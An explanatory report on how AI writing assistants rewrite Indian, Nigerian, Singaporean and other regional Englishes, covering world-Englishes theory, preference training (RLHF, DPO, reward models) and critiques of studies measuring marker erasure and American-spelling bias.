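# Whose English do AI writing assistants enforce? Preference training and the editing of Indian, Nigerian and other regional Englishes

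## What are world Englishes, and how does a model learn what good editing is?

World Englishes are the varieties of English established in different countries, each with its own norms of vocabulary, grammar and politeness. A variety is a form of a language that a community shares, so British and American English are varieties, as are Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. Speakers of all these varieties now ask AI writing assistants to polish their emails. These assistants are language models, and to polish a text they need some standard for what counts as better English.

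"Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest" is a common sentence in Indian offices. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) reports that current language models change it to "Please complete the task and respond promptly."

Of these edits, the change to "revert back" is the closest to a correction, since "revert" already implies "back", and a careful editor in Delhi might cut a word there too. But "revert" meaning "reply" is ordinary Indian English, and Oxford's dictionary for advanced learners labels it as such. The other edits fix no errors. "Please" is less deferential than "kindly". "Do the needful" leaves the reader to work out what is needed, while "complete the task" presupposes that somebody has already set one. "Promptly" is, if anything, brusquer than "at the earliest". Navneet and colleagues count three lost markers here, meaning words,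 phrases or constructions typical of one variety of English.

People disagree about whether "do the needful" is even distinctively Indian. Languagehat's *Do the Needful* reproduces a discussion in which the word historian Dave Wilton calls the phrase current in India but archaic in North America and, he thinks, in Britain. The blogger was unsure about Britain and asked British readers. The Indian politician and writer Shashi Tharoor had also listed the phrase among India's archaisms, but he retracted that in The Week's *Please do the needful* (2018) after a lexicographer from the Oxford English Dictionary corrected him. So an editor who cuts the phrase as old-fashioned may be wrong about British usage as well as Indian.

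### Who sets the norm

The usual map of world Englishes comes from the linguist Braj Kachru, who in the 1980s sorted countries into three circles. The Inner Circle includes countries where most people speak English as a first language, such as Britain, the United States and Australia. The Outer Circle includes former colonies such as India, Nigeria and Singapore, where English is used in government, courts and universities alongside other languages. The Expanding Circle includes countries such as China and Brazil, where people learn English as a foreign language. The map is also a political claim that English belongs to everyone who uses it and that the Inner Circle has no special right to set the standard. In *Norms, Models, and Identities*, Kachru counts India, Nigeria and Singapore among the "norm-providing" countries, together with Britain and the United States, and calls China and Egypt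 "norm-dependent".

The main objection is that the circles sort countries, while English varies from person to person within each country. Bruthiaux (2003), in *Squaring the circles*, argues that the model ignores this variation and encourages descriptions too broad to survive sociolinguistic analysis. Schmitz (2014), in *Looking under Kachru's (1982, 1985) Three Circles Model of World Englishes*, points out that the model doesn't show whether a Singaporean speaks standard Singapore English all day or switches to Singlish, the colloquial form. Schmitz also thinks that critics ask too much of a diagram, which seems fair. The circles are a reasonable guide to who claims authority over English, but they are little help in predicting how any given writer will use it.

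Schneider (2003), in *The Dynamics of New Englishes*, shares the objection. Classing Nigeria or Singapore as second-language countries leaves out the growing number of people there who grow up speaking English. His alternative is a history, in which a colony passes through five phases on the way to setting its own norms:

1. **Foundation.** English speakers arrive, and a few local people learn the language to trade or interpret.
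2. **Exonormative stabilisation.** The colony settles politically, and its English speakers take their standard from outside, usually from educated British English.
3. **Nativisation.** Ties with the mother country weaken. Local people use English widely and reshape it, above all in vocabulary and in the prepositions and objects that go with particular verbs. Conservative speakers write to the newspapers about falling standards, a habit that linguists call the complaint tradition.
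4. **Endonormative stabilisation.** The community accepts its own usage, even in formal writing. Dictionaries of the variety appear, as the Macquarie Dictionary did in Australia in 1981, and people stop saying "English in Australia" and say "Australian English".
5. **Differentiation.** The national variety, now secure, develops regional and social dialects of its own.

American English developed in the same way, and Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary did for it what the Macquarie Dictionary did for Australian English. The British were slow to accept it. Kachru quotes Prince Charles telling the British Council in 1995 that the American version of the language was "very corrupting".

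Linguists disagree about how far Indian and Nigerian English have moved through the five phases. Belibi Enama (2025) compares their views in *Postcolonial Englishes moving towards/past endonormativity*. In 2007 Schneider put both varieties in the third phase, while Joybrato Mukherjee put Indian English in the fourth. By 2022 Ugwuanyi was arguing that Nigerian English had passed through all five. Singapore is a clearer case, in the fourth phase and moving towards the fifth. If Schneider is right about India, educated Indians still disagree about which local forms belong in a formal letter, so an assistant can't follow a settled Indian norm the way it can follow an Australian one.

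### Why the spelling is British

Educated writers in all three countries mostly write "colour" and "programme", whatever phase their country is in. They inherited the British standard from the colonial period, and schools have kept it in place. Schneider notes that in the second phase people adopt the outside norm without much thought. Later generations thought about it more, but Belibi Enama finds that education authorities in the former colonies still promote Standard British English, although many teachers have only a limited command of it. Official syllabuses in Kenya and Cameroon prescribe it by name. The Philippines, which the United States ruled, had an American model instead, so the difference comes from who governed each country and who wrote its schoolbooks.

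American influence has grown since then. Schneider found people discussing it in many of these countries, though in 2003 nobody had studied it systematically on a broad scale.

This history helps us interpret a model's edits. Changing "colour" to "color" in a letter from Lagos moves the text towards American English, but it is much less clear which variety the model favours when it changes "kindly" to "please", because British writers use "please" too.

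### Variety, register and error

A sentence can look odd to an editor because it comes from another variety of English, because of its register, or because it contains a learner's error. Register is the level and kind of language a writer picks for a situation, such as a formal letter or a chat message. A learner's error reflects a gap in the writer's knowledge of English. Only the learner's error plainly calls for correction, and the three are harder to tell apart than they seem.

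The Singaporean particle "lah", which speakers add to a phrase to adjust how forceful they sound, is largely a matter of register. It belongs to Singlish, and the government has run a "Speak Good English" campaign to steer people towards standard English. A Singaporean who writes "can lah" to a friend will usually leave "lah" out of a letter to a ministry. An assistant asked to turn a chat message into a formal letter should therefore drop it, but if the request was only to fix typos, dropping it removes a tone the writer intended. Navneet and colleagues class "lah" with "kindly" as a pragmatic marker, used to manage politeness and social standing, and the five small open models they tested removed such markers more often than regional vocabulary.

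"Prepone" means to move a meeting to an earlier time, and British and American English lack the word. Tharoor believed he had coined it in 1972, until evidence turned up that it was in use in 1913. Anyone who knows "postpone" can guess the meaning, and the only reason to call it an error is that people in London and New York don't say it.

In British and American English "discuss" takes a direct object, and teachers mark "discuss about" wrong. But English speakers talk about, argue about and have discussions about things, so "discuss about" follows the same pattern as these related expressions. *ENL での言語変化は「革新」で,ESL/EFL では「間違い」?* (2022), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes the linguist Jennifer Jenkins, who suggests that non-native speakers may simply be speeding up a natural process of regularisation. She warns against calling a change an innovation when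 native speakers make it and a mistake when others do. New Zealanders, whom nobody treats as learners, have made a change of the same general kind. Schneider records them using "protest" with a direct object, where the older British pattern needs "against".

Researchers have applied the double standard too. In *Linguistic innovations in EFL and ESL*, Deshors, Götz and Laporte (2016) observe that linguists have called new verb patterns innovations when Indian speakers use them, but called very similar ones errors when foreign learners do. Linguists recorded "cope up with" as typical of Singapore English, then found it in other Outer Circle varieties and among learners. Deshors and colleagues conclude that there are no set criteria for objectively separating innovations from errors.

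The Nigerian linguist Ayo Bamgbose suggested five tests of an innovation: how many people use the form, how widely it has spread, whether influential people or media use it, whether dictionaries and grammars record it, and whether people accept it. Li's *When does an unconventional form become an innovation* adds a sixth, whether the form is the popular choice of educated internet users. "Prepone" does well on most of these tests. Many people use "discuss about", but usage guides warn against it, and the tests include no rule for deciding which consideration should win.

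Teachers, who have to decide daily what counts as an error, don't agree either. In *Norms and varieties of English and TESOL teacher agency*, Hamid, Zhu and Baldauf (2014) asked 17 English teachers on a postgraduate course in Australia whether each of seven unconventional usages was intelligible and whether it was an error. No usage got a unanimous verdict on whether it was an error. All 17 teachers understood "a research", but five called it an error, six said it was not and six were unsure. Two other items broke the same rule about countable nouns, and 13 teachers called one an error and 11 the other. The teachers accepted new vocabulary more readily than new grammar, and only two objected to "handphone driving". None of the 17 came from India, Nigeria or Singapore, so the votes are weak evidence of opinion there. In a group discussion, one teacher deferred to whoever writes the exam, saying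 she would tell a student that lots of people say "a research", but that "in a textbook or an exam it would be wrong".

### How an assistant acquires its idea of good English

English has no academy to set its rules. Jonathan Swift proposed one in Britain in 1712 and John Adams proposed one in the United States in 1780, but neither succeeded. People learn the norm indirectly, through channels that Kachru lists: usage manuals, dictionaries, teaching materials, powerful social groups, the media and language tests. Writing assistants now belong on that list. The norm they pass on depends on how their developers trained them, and that training has several stages.

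Training begins with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers collect a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to whatever comes next. A base model trained on enough Indian business letters can continue one in Indian English, but it isn't trained to improve the letter's English. Its training text does, however, reflect judgments about good English. Developers filter the text for quality, and a filter that favours pages resembling encyclopaedias or published books also favours the varieties of English used in them. The remaining text also contains many corrections. Grammar sites print "discuss about" with a line through it, and a model that learns to predict such pages learns which form gets corrected and which replaces it. The base model roughly tallies the most popular usage on the internet, as Li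 proposed, but without his restriction to educated users.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers written by people or by an existing model. If an example answers a request to make an email more professional by replacing "kindly" with "please", the model learns that swap directly. The examples are few compared with the text used in the first stage, so the habits of the people who write them, and the instructions those people follow, can strongly affect what the model learns.

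For mathematics or code, developers can often check an answer automatically. They can't check a polite email this way, so they collect preference data, a record of which of two or more answers a human or AI judge preferred. These preferences depend partly on the judge's taste and on the guidelines, which may require "clear" or "natural" English without specifying natural to whom. They also depend on which answers the judge is given. If both edits have already dropped "do the needful", the judge can't choose to keep it.

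The developers can then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for the judges' approval. The standard way to get from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

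Suppose the edit with "please complete the task" scores 1.2 and an edit that keeps "kindly do the needful" scores 0.8. The difference is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the reward model predicts that about 60 judges in 100 will pick the first. In training, the developers start from the judges' actual choices and adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities fit them. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the prediction.

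The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who reads it. If 60 of the 100 judges are Americans who all choose "please complete the task" and 40 are Indians who all choose "kindly do the needful", the fitted gap between the two scores is 0.4. The gap would be the same if the 60–40 split came from a slight preference for the first version shared by all 100 judges. A reward model trained only on the text and the choices cannot distinguish a mild general preference from a sharp disagreement between two communities.

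The last stage is preference training, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that judges preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model they started with. Write π(y) for the probability that the model now gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability it gave at the start. The algorithm then tries to make the average of this quantity as large as it can:

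$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training can change the model a lot to raise its score, so a 60 per cent preference among judges can become something the model does nearly every time.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It puts β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model on the preference data directly. For each pair, with y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, training reduces

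$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right)$$

This quantity falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to where they started. The judges' preferences shape the model just as they do in RLHF, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

Some decisions about what counts as good editing are made only when someone uses the assistant. The company behind a writing tool usually gives the model standing instructions that the user never sees, which may specify a tone or a spelling. The user then types a request, often just "make this more professional", which specifies a register but not a variety of English. A manager in Mumbai may consider "kindly" entirely professional, but unless the user or the company specifies a country, the model has to rely on its training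 to choose which country's English to follow.

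## How much regional English disappears when a model edits a text?

Navneet and colleagues collected 1,490 texts from email archives, social media and news articles to see what a model does when asked to make a text more professional. They labelled 601 of the texts Indian English, 261 Singaporean and 89 Nigerian. The other 539 were American and served as a baseline. They also compiled 108 markers from the sociolinguistic literature (52 Indian, 32 Singaporean and 24 Nigerian) and used software to find them by matching word patterns.

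Five open models then rewrote every text: Mistral-7B, Apertus-8B, MiMo-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepHat-7B. All are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and DeepHat is a coding model tuned for cybersecurity, so few people would choose it to polish an email. Each model worked under three prompts:

- "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct"
- "Improve the clarity & grammar of this text"
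- "Improve clarity & grammar while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions"

With one rewrite for each text, model and prompt, that makes 22,350 outputs.

The researchers measured the loss with an Identity Erasure Rate, or IER, which is the share of a text's markers that the rewrite no longer contains. If M is the number of markers,

$$\text{IER} = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{output}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

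"Kindly do the needful and revert back" has three markers. A rewrite that keeps only "revert back" has an IER of (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, and "Please complete the task and respond promptly", which keeps none, has an IER of 1. The IER is undefined for a text with no markers, because the formula would divide by zero. Each expression counts as either kept or lost. If the list contains "revert back" but not "revert", a rewrite with "please revert" scores the same as one with "please respond", although "please revert" keeps the Indian usage.

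A second measure, the Semantic Preservation Score or SPS, estimates how much of the meaning survives. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The SPS is the cosine of the angle between the original's list and the rewrite's:

$$\text{SPS} = \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{orig}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{\text{out}}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{orig}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

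If the lists had only two numbers each, say (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both would be vectors of length 1 and the score would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Identical texts score 1. Across 500 items, the scores correlated with human judgments at 0.82.

### What the models removed

Under the "more professional" prompt, the models removed slightly more than half of the markers they were given.

| Kind of marker | Example of an edit | Markers in the texts | Share removed |
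|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic | "discuss about" → "discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Lexical | "do the needful" → "take necessary action" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues predicted that pragmatic markers would disappear most often. "Kindly send the file" and "Please send the file" ask for the same thing, so a model can preserve the content of the request without keeping "kindly". Once the word is gone, a reader can't recover its deference from the rest of the sentence.

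The prompt may explain some of the loss. The texts include social media posts, and dropping "lah" from a tweet is part of the requested change of register. Changing "Respected sir" to "Hello" is harder to justify that way, because it makes the letter less formal. The 71.5 per cent figure includes both kinds of edit, with no breakdown. The researchers also don't give separate rates for India, Singapore and Nigeria, so the study can't show which country's English loses the most.

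The order may also differ in other varieties and tasks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models assigned to different continuations of a text, without asking them to edit anything. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred a continuation in Standard American English, the variety taught and published as standard in the United States. In this study, syntax triggered the preference most strongly.

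### Why the average is only 10 per cent

The paper's headline figure, a mean IER of 10.26 per cent across all outputs, is much lower than 53 per cent. The two milder prompts explain little of the gap, because the mean IER under the "more professional" prompt alone is only 11.6 per cent. The researchers most likely counted texts without markers as zeros, although their definition excludes those texts.

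Their statistics support this reading. To compare the five models, they report an F statistic, which measures how far groups differ relative to the variation within each group. F is 71.6, with 4 and 7,445 degrees of freedom. The second of those degrees of freedom is the number of observations minus the number of groups, so the test used 7,450 outputs, which is all 1,490 texts, including the American ones, for each of the five models. Recalculating F from the published means and standard deviations, with 1,490 texts per model, also gives 71.6.

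The paper also describes every text as containing at least one marker, which can't be true. There were 624 markers in total, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none. Even without the American texts, the 951 regional texts outnumber the markers.

A rough calculation reconciles the two figures. If the models removed an average of 53 per cent of the markers in each text that had any, an overall mean of 11.6 per cent implies that only about 22 per cent of the texts had markers. That would be some 325 texts with about two markers each, which is quite plausible. So the 53 per cent is the better guide to what happens to a listed expression, while the 10 per cent mostly reflects how many texts had no markers to remove.

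The scores for individual models, which run from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B, need the same correction. Scaling them up so that the five models average 53 per cent gives roughly 15 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 89 per cent for Mistral-7B. These are estimates, but the nearly sixfold difference between the two models doesn't depend on the scaling.

Navneet and colleagues also tested the interaction between model and marker type, to check whether the order of the marker types held across models. They report an F of 42.17 with a p-value of 0.031, and one of these figures must be wrong. With this many observations, an F of 42 would give a p-value far below 0.001, while a p-value of 0.031 would correspond to an F of about 2.1. They call the interaction small and conclude that the order holds for every model. But if the p-value is the error, the interaction is more than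 half as strong as the effect of marker type, and some models might well remove syntax or vocabulary first.

### Does keeping the markers cost anything?

Navneet and colleagues call the trade-off between identity and clarity "a myth". Compared with the "more professional" prompt, the preservation prompt gave a 29 per cent lower IER and a slightly higher SPS (0.755 against 0.742). In their regression, erasure accounted for only 6.1 per cent of the variation in similarity. But if nearly four fifths of the texts had no markers, erasure was zero in all of those and couldn't explain any differences in similarity among them.

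Across models, however, those that erased more markers had higher SPS. Mistral-7B kept the fewest markers and had the highest SPS (0.857), while Qwen3-8B kept the most and had the lowest (0.589). The other three models fall between them, and the correlation between erasure and similarity across all five is 0.99. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off between keeping markers and scoring high on similarity, but the pattern suggests one.

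This pattern is odd, because an editor who changes very little should do well on both measures. The researchers may have scored more than the edited text. By default, Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning often quotes the user's text. If the reasoning stayed in the output, the software would have found the original markers in the quotation, and the extra text would have lowered the similarity. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed the reasoning. If they didn't, Qwen3-8B may be no better than the others at keeping Indian English.

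Only about a third of the improvement under the preservation prompt came with the instruction to preserve regional expressions. The plain request for clarity and grammar, which no longer mentions professionalism, had already lowered the IER by 19 per cent, and adding the instruction lowered it by another 12 per cent. On the same rough scaling as before, the models still removed more than a third of the markers when told to preserve them.

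Navneet and colleagues also describe what they call false preservation, in which a marker such as "kindly" stays in the text but no longer conveys hierarchy. For Mistral-7B, false preservation rose from 8 to 23 per cent under the preservation prompt. "Kindly" could lose this meaning if the rest of the sentence became brisker, but their example has the same words before and after editing, and they give no criterion for deciding when the meaning has been lost.

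They also tried two methods that don't depend on the prompt. In constrained decoding, software tags the markers in the original and pushes the model to copy them as it writes. On 200 texts this lowered the IER by 47 per cent, with the SPS within 2 per cent of its previous level. In reranking, the model writes five versions and the software picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{SPS} - 0.3 \times \text{IER}$$

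A version with a similarity of 0.85 that drops every marker scores 0.55, so it ranks below a version with a similarity of 0.80 that keeps them all. Scoring versions this way lowered the IER by 31 per cent. Both results are promising, but the researchers judged each method with the same kind of marker count that the method itself used. Neither method protects a phrase that is missing from the marker list, and the score doesn't count its loss.

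### Whose emails, and whose judgment

Some of the texts came from the emails of Hillary Clinton and of Enron, the failed Texas energy company, which are unlikely sources of Indian or Nigerian English. Enron had a large power project in India, so Indian staff may have written some of its emails, but the researchers don't explain how they decided which variety a text belonged to. They describe choosing texts that contained expressions associated with a variety, but people elsewhere use some of these too, such as "kindly". Because the texts were chosen this way, the results concern a list of well-known expressions and don't show how much an ordinary email from Mumbai would change.

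No speakers of the three varieties judged the rewrites, a gap that Navneet and colleagues acknowledge and plan to fill. They did have a language model label whether each rewrite preserved the markers, and its labels agreed with their counts 89 per cent of the time. This checks the counts, but it doesn't show whether a reader in Lagos would find the new version colder or notice the difference at all.

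The study also doesn't measure how much the models changed everything else. The American texts could have provided this comparison, but the paper reports no results for them. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) gives some idea of the normal amount. Chen and Chen had four open models polish tweets, comments and other messages not chosen for any regional variety of English. When simply asked to polish, the models changed between 10 and 36 per cent of the words. Across all the requests, including one for a more professional version, the range was 2 to 63 per cent. A 53 per cent loss of markers is therefore more than we would expect from simple polishing, but within the range for heavy rewriting of any text.

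Chen and Chen's results on politeness fit the high loss of pragmatic markers. They trained a model to rate the politeness of messages, then checked how well its ratings of the polished versions agreed with human ratings of the originals. For every 10% of the words that polishing changed, agreement fell by 7.8 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the same test for topic. Translating the messages into German and back changed a fifth of the text but reduced agreement much less, so the loss probably came from the attempt to write well rather than from rewording itself. However, the loss was greatest among the rudest messages, whereas "Respected sir" is at the polite end of the scale.

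Navneet and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training data and RLHF, and suggest that Qwen3 did well because its preference training included more varieties of English. These explanations are conjecture. They offer no evidence about what that training included, and they tested only finished models, not the base models those were built from, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the edits.

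### Nigerian news and the grammar checkers

Agbeleoba (2026), in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on four news texts, each in a Nigerian English version and a version in what Agbeleoba calls Standard English. GPT-4 rewrote the texts and rated their professionalism from 1 to 10. The design adapts the matched-guise test, in which linguists play listeners recordings of the same speaker in two varieties and see whether the listeners' opinion of the speaker changes.

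GPT-4 consistently revised Nigerian features towards norms from elsewhere. It also rated the Nigerian versions lower, describing local usages as "informalities" or "errors". Unlike a count of lost markers, these ratings and comments show that GPT-4 treated the Nigerian forms as faults, at least when asked to assess them. The model was also less confident about the sentiment of the Nigerian versions and failed to recognise some local names.

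Agbeleoba describes the ratings as significantly lower, but the experiment has only four pairs. Even if the rating were lower in all four, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. Still, news copy is a good test because it is formal writing by educated Nigerians for a national audience.

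A model may have trouble recognising formal Nigerian English as a variety. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, the Nigerian linguist Esther Airemionkhale describes asking an assistant to rewrite a paragraph of her own work in Nigerian English. It produced Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language. Her co-author Maria Kuteeva got a similar result when she tried ChatGPT on the abstract of an academic article. These are single attempts, but if a model treats "Nigerian English" as Pidgin, it has no obvious Nigerian standard to follow when someone in Abuja asks for a more formal letter.

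Another contributor, Iker Erdocia, works in Dublin and writes "avail of", as people in Ireland do. AI writing assistants flag it and suggest "avail themselves of". Human reviewers do the same, so some of these edits would happen without AI. People who use a grammar checker may not realise they can reject its suggestions. Gruber (2026), in *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master “Standard Academic English”*, cites earlier research on Grammarly, a popular checker, and notes that Grammarly presents every suggestion as the only correct way to write.

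Correction tools readily flag regional usage. In *What can NLP do for linguistics?*, Nguyen, Taslimipoor and Yuan (2025) propose using error-correction software to document non-standard varieties of English, since it detects departures from the standard, which linguists also look for. The same software would offer to correct these features if they appeared in an email.

Grammar correction removes far more traces of a writer's first language when the editor goes beyond actual errors. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, measured this without a list of markers by having GPT-4o guess the first language of the writers of 450 essays. The writers were learners of English from nine language backgrounds, including Hindi. GPT-4o was right for 88.9 per cent of the original essays, 85.1 per cent after human experts had corrected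 only the errors, and 84.2 per cent after a specialised program had done the same. The figure fell to 64.9 per cent when GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, corrected the grammar with no limit on its edits, and to 28.7 per cent when it paraphrased the essays.

One Hindi speaker wrote "Every English learner searches the way how to learn english". The experts changed this to "searches for the way to learn English", which fixes the grammar and keeps the writer's construction. GPT-4o mini's grammar correction was "searches for ways to learn English", and its paraphrase was "seeks ways to improve their skills". The same writer often began points with "As we know", which Uluslu and colleagues link to descriptions of Indian English. The grammar corrections kept the phrase, but the paraphrase used it less, and GPT-4o then classified the writer as a Chinese speaker.

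These writers were learners, so their essays are not samples of the Indian English that educated Indians write. The comparison is still useful because it separates errors from the other features that identify a writer. Correcting the errors lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while the unrestricted grammar correction lowered it by 24, so most of the identifying features it removed were not errors. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT-4o and two small open models changed vocabulary and sentence structure more than human proofreaders did when given the same texts by second-language writers.

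In *Generative AI and English language teaching*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o research on how to assess writing without holding it to native-speaker norms and asked for feedback on a Korean student's essay. The feedback improved, but the model still sometimes applied those norms.

### Newer commercial models

Navneet and colleagues tested only five open models, though they expected commercial models to behave similarly. Experiments on more recent commercial models have used other kinds of English, so they show how heavily these models edit but not what they do to regional words such as "prepone".

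*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which the models received along with comments from a human expert. The models changed the meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the argument by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This suggests that asking only for grammar edits won't reliably protect regional phrases such as "do the needful".

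Larger models from early 2026 also edit heavily. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by having them rewrite 300 personal stories, and tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and the use of "I". All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, though some made much larger changes than others. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32 per cent. Navneet and colleagues got a similar reduction of 29 per cent from their preservation prompt, but the two studies measured different things.

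The instruction largely stopped the models from inserting dramatic or literary phrases, but it was less effective at preserving contractions and first-person pronouns. Models also remove "kindly" and "lah", so a writer in Chennai or Singapore who asks a model to keep their voice may avoid the added phrases but still lose those words.

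## Do the edits pull toward American English or toward a style of no country?

When a model changes an Indian manager's "kindly" to "please", it could be replacing Indian English with American English. It could also be applying a house style, a way of writing that is typical of the model and belongs to no country. Either would explain why a model removes "do the needful", but the two would lead to different edits elsewhere.

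| | Pull toward American English | Pull toward a house style |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Colour" becomes "color" | No particular prediction |
| Vocabulary | "Lift" becomes "elevator", "prepone" becomes "move up" | Words that models favour, such as "delve", replace plainer ones |
| Formality | A casual email stays as casual as an American would make it | Everyone's writing moves to about the same level |
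| Politeness | American formulas replace local ones | The same stock courtesies replace everyone's own |

Edits to American writers' text distinguish the two explanations most clearly. Models that simply Americanise should leave an email from Ohio almost unchanged, whereas models that apply a house style of no country would alter it too. Politeness is the weakest guide, because "please" is consistent with both explanations.

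### American forms in the training data

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced American and British forms from training data to finished answers. They compiled 1,813 pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 use different words, such as "elevator" and "lift".

They first counted both members of each pair in six collections of text used to train base models. The American share of spellings ran from 73 per cent in Wikipedia to 87 per cent in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, with the other four at 75 to 77 per cent. The American share of vocabulary was lower, at 61 to 75 per cent. American forms were also more common in all 21 of the public datasets for later stages of training that they checked. The American share across these datasets was 76 per cent overall, and 81 per cent in the data on preferences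 and safety.

These shares probably overstate the American lead. The count treats "organize" as American, but Oxford University Press also uses that spelling. It treats "check" as American too, although British writers use "cheque" only for the bank document and "check" for every other meaning. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" often meant an online post, but they don't report what an entirely British collection would score.

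The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so a three-to-one lead for American spelling is unsurprising if those two countries supply most of the text. But that ratio poorly represents English writers worldwide, since educated Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans mostly use British spelling.

### How models encode and predict the two spellings

Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, tends to keep common words whole and cut up rarer ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones, a gap of 4.5 per cent. Where the two varieties use different words, such as "elevator" and "lift", the gap is 16 per cent. Of the nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei compared, only the one for Velvet, an Italian model, showed no significant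 gap in spelling. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list as GPT-4's does.

The spelling gaps are small, and British spellings are often a letter longer anyway. An extra token doesn't by itself stop a model from writing "colour".

A more direct test compares the probabilities a model gives to each form. Nayeem and Rafiei put both spellings into identical short sentences, such as "The word is colour", and kept only the pairs with equal numbers of tokens. For each sentence they calculated the loss per token, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it. A higher loss means the model gives the sentence a lower probability.

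All ten models in this test, with between one and eight billion parameters, had a higher average loss for the British version. For the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.189 per token, which makes the American version of a six-token sentence about three times as probable as the British one (e^(6 × 0.189) ≈ 3.1). After Llama was trained as an assistant, the gap was 0.264, which makes the American version about five times as probable. The gap also grew in the other four model families, but the comparison can't show which part of the later training widened it.

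Oddly, the British version had the higher loss in every pair, for all ten models. The word list includes "esthetic" and "aesthetic", and Americans mostly write "aesthetic" too, so the American version should have had the higher loss in some pairs, unless the filters removed those pairs.

### Scoring a whole text with DiAlign

A list of words misses differences of phrasing, such as British "at the weekend" and American "on the weekend". Nayeem and Rafiei therefore built a score called DiAlign, which works as follows:

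1. Cut the text into every run of two to five consecutive words. A text of N words has 4N − 10 of these, so a 50-word answer has 190.
2. Drop the runs that contain names, and those made up entirely of very common words, such as "of the".
3. Look up how often each remaining run occurs in American and British books, using Google's counts for 1950 to 2022. Drop any run that is missing from either set.
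4. Compare the two frequencies, f_A and f_B, with a logarithm that is positive for American runs and negative for British ones:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{f_A}{f_B}$$

5. Give each run a weight, so that runs with nearly equal frequencies count for little. If the run contains a word from the list of pairs, multiply the weight by 1.5:

$$w = \frac{|f_A - f_B|}{f_A + f_B}$$

6. Add up L × w for the American runs to get S_A, and do the same for the British runs, ignoring the minus signs, to get S_B. The American score is S_A/(S_A + S_B), and a text that scores above 0.5 counts as American.

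Take "We painted it my favorite color at the weekend", which mixes the two varieties. It has 26 runs, but suppose that only three survive the filters, with these invented frequencies:

| Run | American books | British books | L | w | L × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favorite color | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| at the weekend | 1 | 8 | −3 | 0.78 | −2.33 |
| painted it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The American score is 3.50/(3.50 + 2.33), or 0.60, so the sentence counts as American. The two varieties would have tied without the extra weight for "favorite" and "color".

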